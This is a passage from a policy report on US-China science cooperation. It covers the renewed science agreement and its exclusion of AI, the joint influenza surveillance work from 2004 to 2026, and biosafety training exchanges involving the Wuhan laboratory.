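China IPR criticises the new agreement for giving no protection to private companies, which are often more exposed than government scientists when relations worsen, and for not committing the governments to tell each other about patents that result from joint work. The second omission is odd, given how much of the dispute concerned patents. China IPR still prefers the agreement to having none.

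### What the exclusion means for AI

DeMarco argued shortly before the renewal that a narrower agreement might work better, because it would keep scientists talking while avoiding the most sensitive subjects. The American negotiators seem to have reasoned similarly. CSIS suggests they may have narrowed the agreement partly to reduce opposition at home from people who see broad cooperation with a rival as inappropriate. They did not win over Moolenaar, but they could tell Congress that no American agency would be helping China with AI or chips. A text that allowed joint AI research would have been much harder to renew in December 2024, when the same administration was tightening controls on semiconductors.

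The agreement survived partly because it left AI out. This precedent is encouraging for people who want the two governments to cooperate on AI safety, because it shows that rivals can protect useful work by settling in advance what they will not share. But the exclusion also means that the oldest science agreement between the two countries provides no ready legal basis for cooperation on AI safety.

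I doubt the agreement could be used to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. According to the American Institute of Physics' summary of the State Department announcement, it excludes work "related to developing" critical and emerging technologies. Testing a model is arguably not developing it, but such tests are dual-use, and the reviewers in Washington would know this. Even without the exclusion, the agreement would suit AI poorly because it covers only governments, while private companies build most of the leading models and hold the records of what went wrong with them.

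The two governments could amend the agreement to admit safety work, but that would give everyone who wanted it to expire a chance to change the text. A separate arrangement is easier, and nothing prevents one. The trade negotiators who handle the AI talks would then have to decide for themselves matters that the agreement already settles for influenza or tsunami research, such as who owns the results and how to handle a dispute. An American engineer who travels to Beijing to compare AI tests would also lack the agreement's weak assurance against detention, unless the negotiators copied it into their own text.

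### Activity since the renewal, and August 2029

Marco Rubio had opposed renewing cooperation as a senator, but after he became secretary of state in January 2025, his department published the new text of the agreement in April. Little seems to have happened under it that year. Exchanges between the two countries had collapsed during the pandemic, and only some university science had resumed. CSIS described government-to-government cooperation in 2025 as "highly constrained" and did not expect this to change soon. It blamed the agreement's narrower scope, expanding export controls in both countries, and cuts to American research funding.

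The agreement is clearly in force, but it is unclear how much the agencies have done under it since mid-2025. Congress no longer receives regular reports on the agreement, although the House bill would have required a yearly list of every joint project. Without such a list, routine work between, say, two weather services can continue unnoticed for years, so a lack of news is poor evidence that it has stopped. No crisis is known to have tested the new text.

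The exclusion may also grow. Washington decides which technologies count as critical and emerging, and AI is spreading into the fields the agreement still covers. A joint project on storm forecasting might now depend on a machine learning model, and reviewers would have to decide whether to treat it as weather research or AI research. CSIS already worries that national security rules have expanded to touch every field.

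The current term ends in late August 2029, and the governments will then have to decide whether to extend the agreement and any accords that share its end date. The next American president will take office that January, which leaves about seven months to review the agreement, obtain authority to negotiate and settle a text with Beijing. Last time, the two governments signed nearly sixteen months after the first missed deadline. Unless officials start in 2028, the most likely outcome is another short extension, perhaps signed late.

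## Influenza: exchanging viruses, data and staff

American and Chinese influenza specialists first discussed tracking the virus together in 1978, the year before their governments signed the science agreement. Their exchange has outlasted a health memorandum, a pandemic and American membership of the World Health Organization (WHO). The exchange has been less dependable in emergencies. It worked well when a new bird flu appeared in China in 2013, but a few years later American laboratories waited more than a year for samples of the same virus. In early 2020 Chinese authorities were slow to release what they knew about COVID-19.

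### From a clinic to a vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly and manufacturers need months to make a vaccine, so someone has to choose well in advance which viruses it should protect against. WHO organises this work through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network that gathers samples from patients in more than 130 countries, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026).

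Doctors at selected clinics and hospitals, called sentinel sites, swab patients with flu symptoms. A nearby laboratory tests the swabs and identifies the type of influenza, and some laboratories also grow the virus. National influenza centres then send a selection of viruses to seven larger laboratories, the WHO collaborating centres. One is at the US CDC in Atlanta and another is at the China CDC in Beijing. The rest are in Memphis, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Koltsovo, in Russia.

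The collaborating centres read each virus's genes and test whether the current vaccine is likely to work against it. In the main test, they infect a ferret with a known virus and later collect its blood serum, which by then contains antibodies. They dilute the serum in steps and mix it with the new virus and red blood cells. Influenza viruses make these cells clump together unless antibodies block them. The serum's titre is the greatest dilution that still prevents clumping, so a 320-fold dilution gives a titre of 320. A much lower titre against the new virus than against the known one means that the antibodies recognise the new virus poorly.

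WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) gives an example involving both countries. Serum raised against the influenza B virus in the existing vaccine had a titre of 320 against that virus, but only 20 against a recent virus from Shandong in eastern China and 40 against a recent one from Colorado. Serum raised against a newer virus from Pennsylvania had a titre of 160 against both the Shandong and Colorado viruses. Similar viruses were becoming more common in both East Asia and North America, and the experts replaced the old vaccine virus.

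The experts meet every February to choose vaccine viruses for the next northern winter and every September for the southern one. They also review animal viruses that have infected people and decide whether laboratories should prepare a candidate vaccine virus, a starting stock for a vaccine, in case one of them begins to spread. According to WHO (2026), national regulators and drug companies use the recommendations to license and produce vaccines.

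A laboratory can send a gene sequence abroad in seconds, but the ferret test requires the virus itself. Shipping the virus takes paperwork, official approval and a licensed carrier, which gives a government several chances to stop the shipment.

The United States gets an early look at viruses from China, where new ones often appear. China has about a fifth of the world's people and produces 5 billion chickens and ducks a year. Zhang, Dong and colleagues, in *One Hundred Years of Influenza Since the 1918 Pandemic*, trace the 1957 pandemic to an outbreak in Guizhou, in south-west China, and the 1968 pandemic virus to Hong Kong. They also report that since the 1990s the Chinese National Influenza Center (CNIC), now part of the China CDC, has sent more than 4,000 seasonal strains to WHO collaborating centres. China gets warning of viruses from elsewhere, and since 2010 it has had a place among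 the experts who choose the vaccine. For many years it also got American training and money.

### The agreements of 2004 and 2005

The US CDC began paying for some of China's influenza surveillance under agreements it signed with CNIC in 1989. It first paid CNIC directly and later sent the money through WHO. China's surveillance system was modern by 2000, but it had only eight laboratories and 31 sentinel hospitals, and the data were often late or incomplete. Both governments saw how much they could miss when SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2003.

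In 2004 CNIC and the US CDC signed a cooperative agreement, a type of American grant in which the funding agency also takes part in the work. They wanted to expand China's network and enable it to spot a new virus early, as well as track ordinary flu. In September 2007 the US CDC posted its first influenza specialist to China, with one to three local staff.

The two health ministries signed a broader memorandum on infectious diseases in October 2005. According to the US health department (HHS), it grew out of a conversation between Presidents Bush and Hu during the SARS outbreak. Ministers were to meet every two years, and a committee of 11 senior officials and experts was to oversee the work. The memorandum also provided for a secretariat and a programme office inside the China CDC, so health cooperation had the permanent staff that the joint commission under the 1979 agreement lacked.

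The committee met regularly for years. At its ninth meeting, in December 2014, members reviewed the past year's work and fund management, approved the next year's plans and agreed to renew the memorandum in 2015, according to *China and US cooperate in new emerging and re-emerging contagious diseases*, from China's National Health Commission. But the memorandum expired in 2017, after negotiations over its terms stalled.

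### What ten years of work produced

*A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the influenza programme, covering 2004 to 2014. Its authors worked for CNIC, the US CDC and WHO, so the people who ran the programme were also judging it. Their counts of laboratories and samples are probably sound, but their explanations of its success deserve more caution.

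| China's influenza network | 2000 | 2005 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 8 | 63 | 411 | 408 |
| Sentinel hospitals | 31 | 197 | 556 | 554 |

The network collected 38,039 specimens in 2006 and 455,180 in 2014. Its laboratories isolated 3,565 viruses in 2006 and 28,685 in 2014.

China paid for most of this growth. In 2009 alone, the Chinese government spent the equivalent of $46 million expanding the network. Shu and colleagues give no total for American spending and describe it as a supplement for particular projects. China had strong reasons to expand after SARS and the 2009 flu pandemic, and would probably have built most of these laboratories without American help.

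The American contribution is clearer in the skills of CNIC's staff. Fifteen CNIC employees trained in Atlanta for one to 18 months. With US CDC support, CNIC then gave lectures to 2,320 people from laboratories and hospitals across China and practical training to 450 laboratory specialists. The Americans also helped CNIC start testing viruses for drug resistance. CNIC tested 31 viruses in 2004 and 3,929 in 2014.

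The two agencies agreed at the start that China's national programme would soon take over and maintain whatever they added. This made the work less vulnerable to a dispute, because the laboratories could carry on if American money stopped. But it also meant that China needed the Americans less as the programme succeeded.

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the programme had little effective coordination with China's animal health authorities, an important weakness because bird flu starts in birds. The US CDC could have an excellent relationship with CNIC and still learn little about what was spreading on poultry farms.

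### Checking that laboratories agree

Results from 400 laboratories are hard to use if one laboratory would call a sample positive and another would call it negative. Proficiency testing checks for such disagreements. An organiser sends every laboratory an identical set of samples, without revealing what they contain, and checks the results against the known contents. A laboratory that gets a sample wrong can then look for the cause, such as a contaminated reagent or a badly trained technician.

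CNIC assessed its network every year from 2008. The figures below show how many city and county laboratories took part in its assessment of genetic tests for influenza, and how many got every answer right.

| Year | Laboratories taking part | Completely correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 31 | 27 | 87% |
| 2009 | 367 | 293 | 80% |
| 2010 | 372 | 299 | 80% |
| 2011 | 370 | 359 | 97% |
| 2012 | 370 | 342 | 92% |
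| 2013 | 371 | 356 | 96% |
| 2014 | 243 | 234 | 96% |

Shu and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 87 to 96 per cent, which understates the improvement. Only 31 laboratories took part in 2008, and the score dropped when hundreds of new ones joined. It is better to measure from 2009, when 74 laboratories made at least one mistake, compared with only 15 four years later. The number taking part fell in 2014 because some provinces had started to assess most of their own laboratories.

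CNIC set and marked this test itself. It also takes an annual test that WHO runs for national laboratories, and has answered everything correctly since 2007. The WHO test is more useful to a foreign partner because American virologists can trust CNIC's laboratory work without relying on CNIC's own assessment of it.

Proficiency testing shows whether a laboratory can identify a virus, but it cannot measure how honestly or quickly the laboratory will report one. Laboratories know they are being tested, and a government may still stop a laboratory with a perfect score from reporting what it finds.

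### H7N9 in 2013

By 2013 the two agencies had already worked together in one emergency, the pandemic caused by a new H1N1 virus that emerged in North America in 2009. The US CDC sent CNIC the virus's gene sequence, and CNIC used it to develop test kits, which went out to laboratories across China. CNIC also gave free kits to 13 other countries. The directors and experts of the two CDCs held regular conference calls, and the American team in Beijing helped its Chinese colleagues assess the risk.

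Four years later, in February 2013, people in China began falling ill with H7N9, a bird flu that had never been known to infect humans. It caused few or no symptoms in poultry, so people had no warning from sick birds, but it killed about 40 per cent of the people with confirmed infections.

| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Shanghai and Anhui Province send CNIC specimens from three critically ill pneumonia patients, with an influenza virus of unknown subtype. CNIC identifies H7N9 within days. |
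| 31 March | CNIC notifies WHO, within a week of receiving the specimens. Chinese scientists post gene sequences in GISAID, a database that influenza laboratories share. |
| About 11 April | *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a description of the first cases, 11 days after CNIC confirmed them. |
| 18–24 April | Chinese and foreign experts, including Americans, investigate together in Beijing and Shanghai, and later publish their report. |
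| By mid-May | CNIC has shared the virus with other WHO collaborating centres. |
| Later in 2013 | CNIC trains specialists from seven Asian countries to test for H7N9 antibodies. |

CNIC's one-week notification time is measured from when the specimens reached Beijing. By then, several weeks had passed since the first patient fell ill, while local hospitals and laboratories tried to identify the illness. Even so, the response was very different from the one in 2003, when Chinese authorities were slow to admit the scale of SARS.

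The staff exchanges continued during the outbreak. Two US CDC epidemiologists went to China to help analyse the data and design studies of how people were catching the virus. Two senior CNIC scientists spent three months in Atlanta learning a more detailed method of sequencing the virus. CNIC also worked with the US CDC and other laboratories to adapt antibody tests to H7N9 and shared its testing protocols with WHO.

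Several things helped. CNIC could identify a new virus on its own, so it did not have to choose between asking for help and staying silent. The people on both sides already knew each other, and Shu and colleagues think this sped up the joint response. They are not neutral on this point, but specialists who had spent a year in Atlanta would at least have known whom to call. China also had a reason to look open, since its reputation had suffered badly over SARS.

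### The missing samples

H7N9 returned every winter. The worst season ran from October 2016 to September 2017, with 758 human cases across most of China's provinces. A new form, deadly to poultry as well as people, also appeared. American laboratories wanted samples because a vaccine based on the 2013 virus might no longer match the viruses in circulation.

In August 2018, The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of the H7N9 flu virus from the United States for more than a year despite persistent requests (Baumgaertner, 2018, *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*). Countries in WHO's influenza network have agreed to transfer viruses with pandemic potential "in a timely manner". Larry Kerr, an American health official, said the process normally takes several months, according to an extract from the article in University of Toledo's *China has not provided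 samples of the dangerous virus, H7N9* (2018). The US CDC was still waiting for "several viral samples", so others may already have arrived.

The Times also reported scientists' complaints that China had refused to share clinical data from patients, as quoted in FluTrackers' *China refuses to provide H7N9 avian influenza virus sample* (2018). Chinese officials claimed to have almost eradicated the virus by vaccinating poultry. That claim holds up fairly well, since Zhang and colleagues count only five human cases from September 2017, when the vaccination campaign began, to September 2019. But the American laboratories still needed the samples in case the virus came back.

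China's reason for holding the samples back is unclear. Fierce Pharma's *China has withheld samples of deadly avian influenza strain from U.S. researchers* suggested that the trade war might be responsible. The trade war may have prolonged the delay, but the Americans had been waiting since at least the summer of 2017, before the large tariffs of 2018. The health memorandum also expired in 2017, which removed a committee where American officials could have raised the problem, but there is no evidence that this caused the delay.

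The delay did little visible harm because H7N9 never spread easily between people. If it had started to in the winter of 2017, American vaccine makers would have had to prepare with whatever older samples and published sequences they had.

### Fewer Americans in Beijing

At the same time, the United States was reducing its own staff in China. The US CDC had about 47 people there when President Trump took office in January 2017 and about 14 when COVID-19 appeared, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. Eleven of the 14 were local employees, according to a December 2019 CDC fact sheet. Not every lost post had helped to detect outbreaks, because roughly a third of the staff before the cuts had worked on HIV, in a programme that was ending as China took over more of the work.

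Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, worked inside the China CDC, advising a programme that trains Chinese field epidemiologists, who travel to outbreaks and trace how they started. She left in July 2019, during the US-China trade dispute, after learning that the US government would cut her post that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*, a summary of reporting by Reuters. By the end of 2019, the programme had 279 graduates, 70 of whom held leadership positions in Chinese public health agencies.

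During the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden said that Trump had cut the CDC's staff in China from 44 to about four. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, checked this against CDC figures and found that more people had remained than Biden said, but that no American was left in the jobs most relevant to the new coronavirus.

If Quick had stayed, she might have heard from her former trainees that something was wrong in Wuhan before an official told Washington, because they were among the people China would send to investigate an outbreak. An embassy cannot quickly replace contacts like these, though they would not have given her the power to order anyone to release a sample.

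### The first weeks of COVID-19

After SARS, China built an online system for reporting dangerous infections. By 2004 it connected every disease control centre and nearly all large health facilities. The system should have alerted Beijing quickly when patients in Wuhan began falling ill with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a public notice by the city's health authorities.

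Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new virus's genome by the first days of January. It became public on 11 January, when a Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen released it through an Australian colleague. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. With H7N9, by contrast, Chinese scientists had posted sequences on the day CNIC notified WHO.

The COVID-19 genome was a little over a week late, and the H7N9 samples were more than a year late. The shorter delay mattered far more because COVID-19 was already spreading between people and laboratories could not design reliable tests without the sequence. Once scientists had the sequence, they used it to develop vaccines within a year. China's laboratories were clearly able to do the work, as their proficiency scores would suggest, but officials caused the delay by restricting what the laboratories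 could publish.

American specialists gained access to Wuhan early in the pandemic through a WHO team. Direct cooperation was harder, especially once the two governments began arguing about where the virus came from. But the American and Chinese CDCs held regular online meetings from early in the pandemic, on subjects including vaccine effectiveness, measles and monkeypox, according to the CDC. Their directors resumed their annual meeting in January 2022 after a gap of about five years.

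### After the American withdrawal from WHO

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, WHO was reporting by 12 February that the US CDC had stopped sharing seasonal flu data with WHO's surveillance platforms and communicating directly about seasonal flu. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

CDC scientists nevertheless took part by video in the vaccine meeting in Istanbul the next month. The US health department told NPR that the scientists would share surveillance data and technical expertise, and that this did not change its position on leaving WHO. WHO's list of advisers for the meeting includes Rebecca Kondor from the Atlanta centre and Dayan Wang from the Beijing centre, so the US and Chinese influenza laboratories were still working together on the same expert panel after the United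 States had left WHO.

The loss of American money had a more immediate effect. The United States had been giving WHO more than $680 million a year, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*. WHO pays to ship influenza samples to the collaborating centres, and shipments fell in 2025. WHO's Wenqing Zhang told reporters in February 2026 that laboratories had since made up the shortfall and shared more viruses than before. Many rich countries now pay for their own shipments, which leaves WHO's money for poorer ones. Dan Jernigan, who led the US CDC's centre for emerging infections until 2025, warned that this "does not mean things are back to normal".

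The ferret tests from that meeting are good evidence that laboratories were still sharing viruses across borders. One laboratory, which WHO does not name, tested both the influenza B virus from Shandong and viruses from ten American states, so it had recent viruses from both countries.

China was also still reporting human infections with animal viruses. Of the 25 cases WHO counted between late September 2025 and the February meeting, 17 were in China, including 14 of a bird flu called H9N2. WHO responded by recommending an updated candidate vaccine virus for H9N2, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant*. None of these viruses was spreading between people, however, so the reports are better evidence of China's willingness to share routine bad news than of how it would behave in a crisis.

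Some of the data is public. CNIC publishes a weekly report in English, which the US CDC helped it start. A 2026 edition from the China CDC shows that in the previous year 98 per cent of the H1N1 viruses it had analysed resembled the one in the vaccine, but only 64 per cent of the H3N2 viruses resembled the version that manufacturers grow in eggs. American scientists can read this without an agreement with Beijing, although a public summary cannot replace the viruses themselves.

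The Americans may have lost influence by attending remotely. Jernigan worried that other countries would have less reason to pick viruses that matter to the United States if its scientists were not in the room. But in February the experts still chose an H1N1 virus from Missouri and, for cell-grown vaccines, the influenza B virus from Pennsylvania. They kept both in September for the 2027 southern hemisphere vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. It is unclear whether US CDC scientists took part in the September meeting.

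The American side of the exchange is also changing. In September 2026 the US CDC announced it was merging its Influenza Division, CNIC's partner since the 2004 agreement, into a larger division for respiratory viruses. It plans no staff cuts as part of the merger, according to CIDRAP's *CDC merges its flu, COVID divisions to ‘strengthen operational efficiency’*. But the agency as a whole has 30 per cent fewer employees than before Trump's second term. In October CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors* reported that the offices in Angola and South Sudan had closed, that Zimbabwe's would close by the end of the year and that about a dozen more would follow. The report does not name Beijing among them. The US CDC still describes influenza work and joint training at its Beijing office, but does not say how many Americans now work there.

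## Laboratory biosafety: training, standards and access

American and Chinese specialists also cooperated on keeping dangerous microbes inside the laboratory. Between 2013 and 2019, staff from China's first maximum-containment laboratory, in Wuhan, trained at a similar one in Galveston, Texas, and scientists from both countries held a series of workshops on laboratory safety. France helped build the Wuhan laboratory and trained some of its staff. Little of this cooperation continued after the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in Wuhan.

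### Biosafety levels and accidents abroad

Biosafety means preventing the accidental release of pathogens, while biosecurity means preventing their theft or misuse. Laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the microbe and how it will be used.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill | Ordinary laboratory hygiene |
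| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted entry, protective clothing, and enclosed cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause severe disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Inward airflow, double doors, and cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Microbes that are often fatal and mostly have no reliable cure, such as Ebola | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, and strict decontamination on the way out |

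A biosafety level is a set of equipment and rules, and the rules only work if staff follow them. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019), who work at the Wuhan laboratory, point out in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* that many recorded accidents come from human error. Their article describes how the laboratory trains people.

Other countries have reason to care about this training because an infected laboratory worker can board a plane before feeling ill. In 2004, a year after the SARS epidemic, a researcher at a Beijing laboratory caught the virus and passed it to her mother, who died. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Scientific American that SARS had escaped from high-containment laboratories in Beijing several times. Foot-and-mouth disease also leaked from a British laboratory in 2007, and safety violations shut down a prominent American facility at Fort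 Detrick in 2019, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Biological Threats and Biosecurity Infrastructures*. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Governments build more maximum-containment laboratories after each epidemic. By 2018 more than 50 were operating, under construction or at an advanced stage of planning. Peters (2018) calls this a paradox, since each new laboratory meant to protect people is also another place where an accident or theft could happen.

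### Training at Galveston

The Galveston National Laboratory, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch, has trained people from more than 45 countries. Its relationship with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which runs the Wuhan laboratory, began in 2013, according to Galveston's *The Galveston National Lab and Wuhan Institute of Virology* (2020).

The most detailed record of the exchange is a list of visits in Wernick's *UT System Supplemental Response to Department of Education* (2020). The University of Texas's lawyers sent it in reply to a US Education Department investigation, which demanded information in 2020 about the university's dealings with the Wuhan institute.

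| Date | Who took part from Wuhan | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Two senior scientists, online | Joined the first day of a five-day course on data quality in animal studies |
| April 2015 | The laboratory's director | Discussed level-4 training and toured part of the Galveston laboratory |
| April–May 2016 | One staff member | Took a short course on building management, basic operations and containment |
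| October 2017 | The institute's deputy director | Gave a one-hour seminar on immunity to viruses |
| April 2018 | Two researchers | Attended two and a half days of teaching on running a level-3 laboratory |
| August 2018 | The laboratory's director | Gave a seminar on the Wuhan laboratory and toured part of Galveston's |

This is less safety teaching than the phrase "trained at Galveston" suggests. The longer stays probably mattered more. Eight other placements brought Wuhan scientists to Galveston as postdoctoral fellows or visiting researchers, mostly to study viruses such as Zika and West Nile. One of them, Han Xia, worked there from 2013 to 2016 before going home to Wuhan. She returned for the 2018 course and was later the lead author of the article on Wuhan's own training programme.

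That programme's formal requirements are fairly demanding. Trainees must score over 90 per cent in a written exam before they practise in pressurised suits in a mock laboratory that contains no microbes. They then work in the real laboratory under a mentor, and the director reviews their record before certifying them. Xia and colleagues report that the main instructors were staff who had trained abroad: four in Lyon, two in Galveston and one in Australia.

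The directors of the two laboratories, James Le Duc in Galveston and Yuan Zhiming in Wuhan, wrote in a 2018 *Science* editorial, *Network for safe and secure labs*, that they had "succeeded in transferring proven best practices". They were judging their own project, and nobody outside it seems to have checked whether the practices became routine. They also admitted that they had not yet found money for joint research or a workable way to exchange specimens.

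Their October 2017 memorandum let either laboratory ask the other to return or destroy "secret files", a term that covered any documents, data or equipment from their joint work. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning nonprofit that obtains official records, published the memorandum in *Wuhan lab can delete data in 'explosive' legal agreement with U.S. lab*. The university told the group that its agreements with three Chinese laboratories were "poorly drafted" and might have broken Texas law. Research partners often promise confidentiality, but a right to have records erased is unsuitable for safety work, because investigators need those records after an accident.

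### The academies' workshops

The US National Academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a wider exchange, with workshops in September 2015, in Wuhan in 2017, in Galveston in January 2018 and, in January 2019, in Harbin, where China was preparing another level-4 laboratory. According to the National Academies' *U.S.-China Bilateral Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections*, the American participants included current and former directors of level-4 laboratories and former military biodefence experts, who met the heads of China's level-4 laboratories. They discussed laboratory management and security, the sharing of research data and the responsible use of gene editing.

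The participants exchanged advice and met possible research partners, but they had no known duty to report accidents to each other. Attendance also depended on the two governments, since visa problems kept Yuan from the Galveston meeting. In May 2019 the American side drafted a plan for another meeting that autumn in Kunming, in south-west China, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections, Laboratory Safety* (2019).

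The American academies still list the laboratory dialogue as in progress. But when they resumed workshops with Chinese scientists after the pandemic began, they chose less sensitive subjects. The National Academies' *China-U.S. Scientific Engagement* (2022) covers biodiversity, and its 2023 successor covers planetary health.

### French help in Wuhan

France gave China much more help than the United States did. Under an October 2004 agreement, French firms designed the Wuhan laboratory after one in Lyon and installed its containment systems. In return, China promised to draw on French law to strengthen its rules on holding and moving pathogens, and it accepted safeguards that included an inventory of virus strains.

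French defence officials had opposed the project because they feared the Chinese army would copy the laboratory. Laske and Massey report in *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab* that officials who had to carry out the agreement asked what France would do if China broke its promises, and that their managers admitted they had no response to propose. One official said that Chinese rules did not distinguish between safety and security, so the two sides were not always discussing the same problem.

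China's accreditation service certified the laboratory in January 2017. When the French prime minister inaugurated it the next month, about 50 French scientists were supposed to take part in joint research there. Laske and Massey found that none had taken up a post by 2020 and that the joint steering committee had not met since June 2016. Inserm, the French medical research institute that runs the Lyon laboratory, had trained nine Chinese researchers for three weeks each. Its laboratory director had visited the Wuhan building several times but had never seen it in operation.

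France still had some access to the Wuhan institute. In an answer to a member of parliament, published as Dupont-Aignan's *Accord franco-chinois du 9 octobre 2004*, the French government said that a French expert had been helping the institute with risk and quality management since 2017. The French ambassador told parliament under oath that this expert worked inside the laboratory, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 74* (2020). The member of parliament had asked whether the laboratory met two international quality standards, but the government replied only that the expert was there to help it do so.

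French officials also contributed to the breakdown. They refused repeated Chinese requests for virus strains, and the head of Inserm would not approve more technical help because France could not monitor how the laboratory used it. Roselyne Bachelot, a former health minister, told Laske and Massey that she did not know whether China had excluded the French or France had lost interest.

### What American diplomats wrote in 2018

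Ping Chen, a US health official, toured the Wuhan laboratory in late 2017 with one of its technicians, who said that staff had to learn everything from zero. Chen concluded in her *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory* that there was a clear need for training. She also wrote that the French laboratory provided no training in laboratory operations, which contradicts the accounts given by Inserm and by Xia and colleagues. The technician may have meant that the French were not training people at that point, or may not have known about the earlier courses.

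Much of Chen's note reappears in *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), a cable that the U.S. Embassy in Beijing sent to Washington on 19 January 2018. In the partly redacted text, the diplomats reported "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" to operate the laboratory safely. They also described confusing Chinese rules. For example, the health authorities had approved research on Ebola, but the government would not let the laboratory import the virus. Wuhan staff wanted more American help, and the diplomats thought the Galveston partnership might ease the shortage over time.

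A second cable, sent from the consulate in Wuhan in April 2018, followed a visit by American officials in late March. It described the shortage of trained staff as an opportunity for expert exchange, according to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. CNN (2020) reported that the cable also quoted a French official promising that French guidance and biosafety training would continue.

The Washington Post column *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (2020) made the cables famous that April. Its columnist wrote that the first cable warned that the laboratory's work on bat coronaviruses "represented a risk of a new SARS-like pandemic". The text released three months later does not support this. In it, the diplomats described the bat viruses themselves as the danger and called continued study of them "critical" to predicting outbreaks. The redacted passages could contain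 a warning about the research, but the visible text reads more like a case for supporting it.

Neither cable reports an accident. Both deal mainly with the new level-4 laboratory, but Shi Zhengli, the institute's leading coronavirus specialist, said in 2020 that her team did its coronavirus research at levels 2 and 3. The staff shortage is therefore little evidence of conditions in the level-2 and level-3 laboratories, where an accident with a bat coronavirus would most likely have happened. The cables are good evidence that Wuhan scientists were telling Americans about their problems two years before the pandemic.

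### The dispute over COVID-19's origin

The Galveston partnership gave the Americans a contact when the outbreak began. On 22 January 2020, Le Duc urged Yuan to find a way to share virus samples quickly and copied in the head of the China CDC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wuhan lab and web of Chinese red tape that delayed US scientists*. But Chinese approval procedures held up the samples, delaying the Texas researchers' work.

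In early 2020, Le Duc suggested that his Wuhan colleagues investigate whether the virus could have come from their own institute, and he sent them specific questions about its work. The emails appear in U.S. Right to Know's *Biosafety expert close to Wuhan Institute of Virology urged associates there*. The same group later reported, in *What would Jim do?*, that nobody had carried out the investigation he proposed. Few outsiders could have raised the subject with Yuan so directly, but Le Duc had no way to get an answer.

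Researchers still do not know how the pandemic began. Many of the earliest known patients lived near or had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan institute collected and experimented on related coronaviruses, but nobody has shown that it had this virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. Shi said she compared the virus with her team's samples and found no match, but outsiders have not been able to repeat her check against the institute's full records.

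A team of WHO experts spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021 investigating the origin of Covid-19. They had a guided visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology and interviewed some of its scientists, then judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", according to Inference's *Casse-tête chinois*. WHO's director-general said the possibility needed more investigation, but that July China rejected a plan for a second study that would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a jump from animals, but it could not rule out an accident because China had not provided the laboratory information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies have disagreed with each other about the origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence.

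Releasing the laboratory's records might have helped clear it if it was not responsible. But Chinese officials had reason to doubt that American politicians would accept evidence in its favour, and evidence against it would have been a disaster for them. Even ambiguous records, such as a note of a sick employee or a minor equipment fault, could have hurt them.

### Funding bans

The clearest American claim to the institute's records came from a research grant. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded some of the institute's bat coronavirus research through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. NIH cut off the money in 2020 and later asked for the laboratory notebooks, which the institute did not provide. In September 2023 the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, citing the missing records and an experiment that had probably exceeded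 the grant's limit on virus growth.

The decision is easy to defend, because a funder that cannot see the notebooks cannot tell whether the work was safe. It changed little in practice, because the institute had received no NIH money since 2020. It also left the United States with nothing more to withhold if it later wanted the notebooks.

In May 2025, President Trump went further with an executive order requiring agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, other countries of concern, and any country whose oversight the United States considers inadequate. Such research could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Agencies must also end support for other life science research in those countries if it could threaten public health. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science grants for up to five years.

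The order restricts research funding but does not forbid Americans to teach biosafety. Still, a university that depends on federal grants would probably hesitate to invite Wuhan staff to another course. People who handle dangerous pathogens most need safety training, but they are now the riskiest people for an American laboratory to host.

### The Tianjin guidelines

In July 2021, the month China rejected the second WHO study, scientists published a code of conduct that Americans and Chinese had written together. The code, called the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, came from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. Scientists from about 20 countries contributed.

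The guidelines contain ten principles for institutions and governments to adapt into their own codes. Under these principles, scientists should consider at every stage of a project how their work could cause harm, and weigh the benefits and risks of publishing it. Institutions should train their staff and have procedures for spotting and reducing risks.

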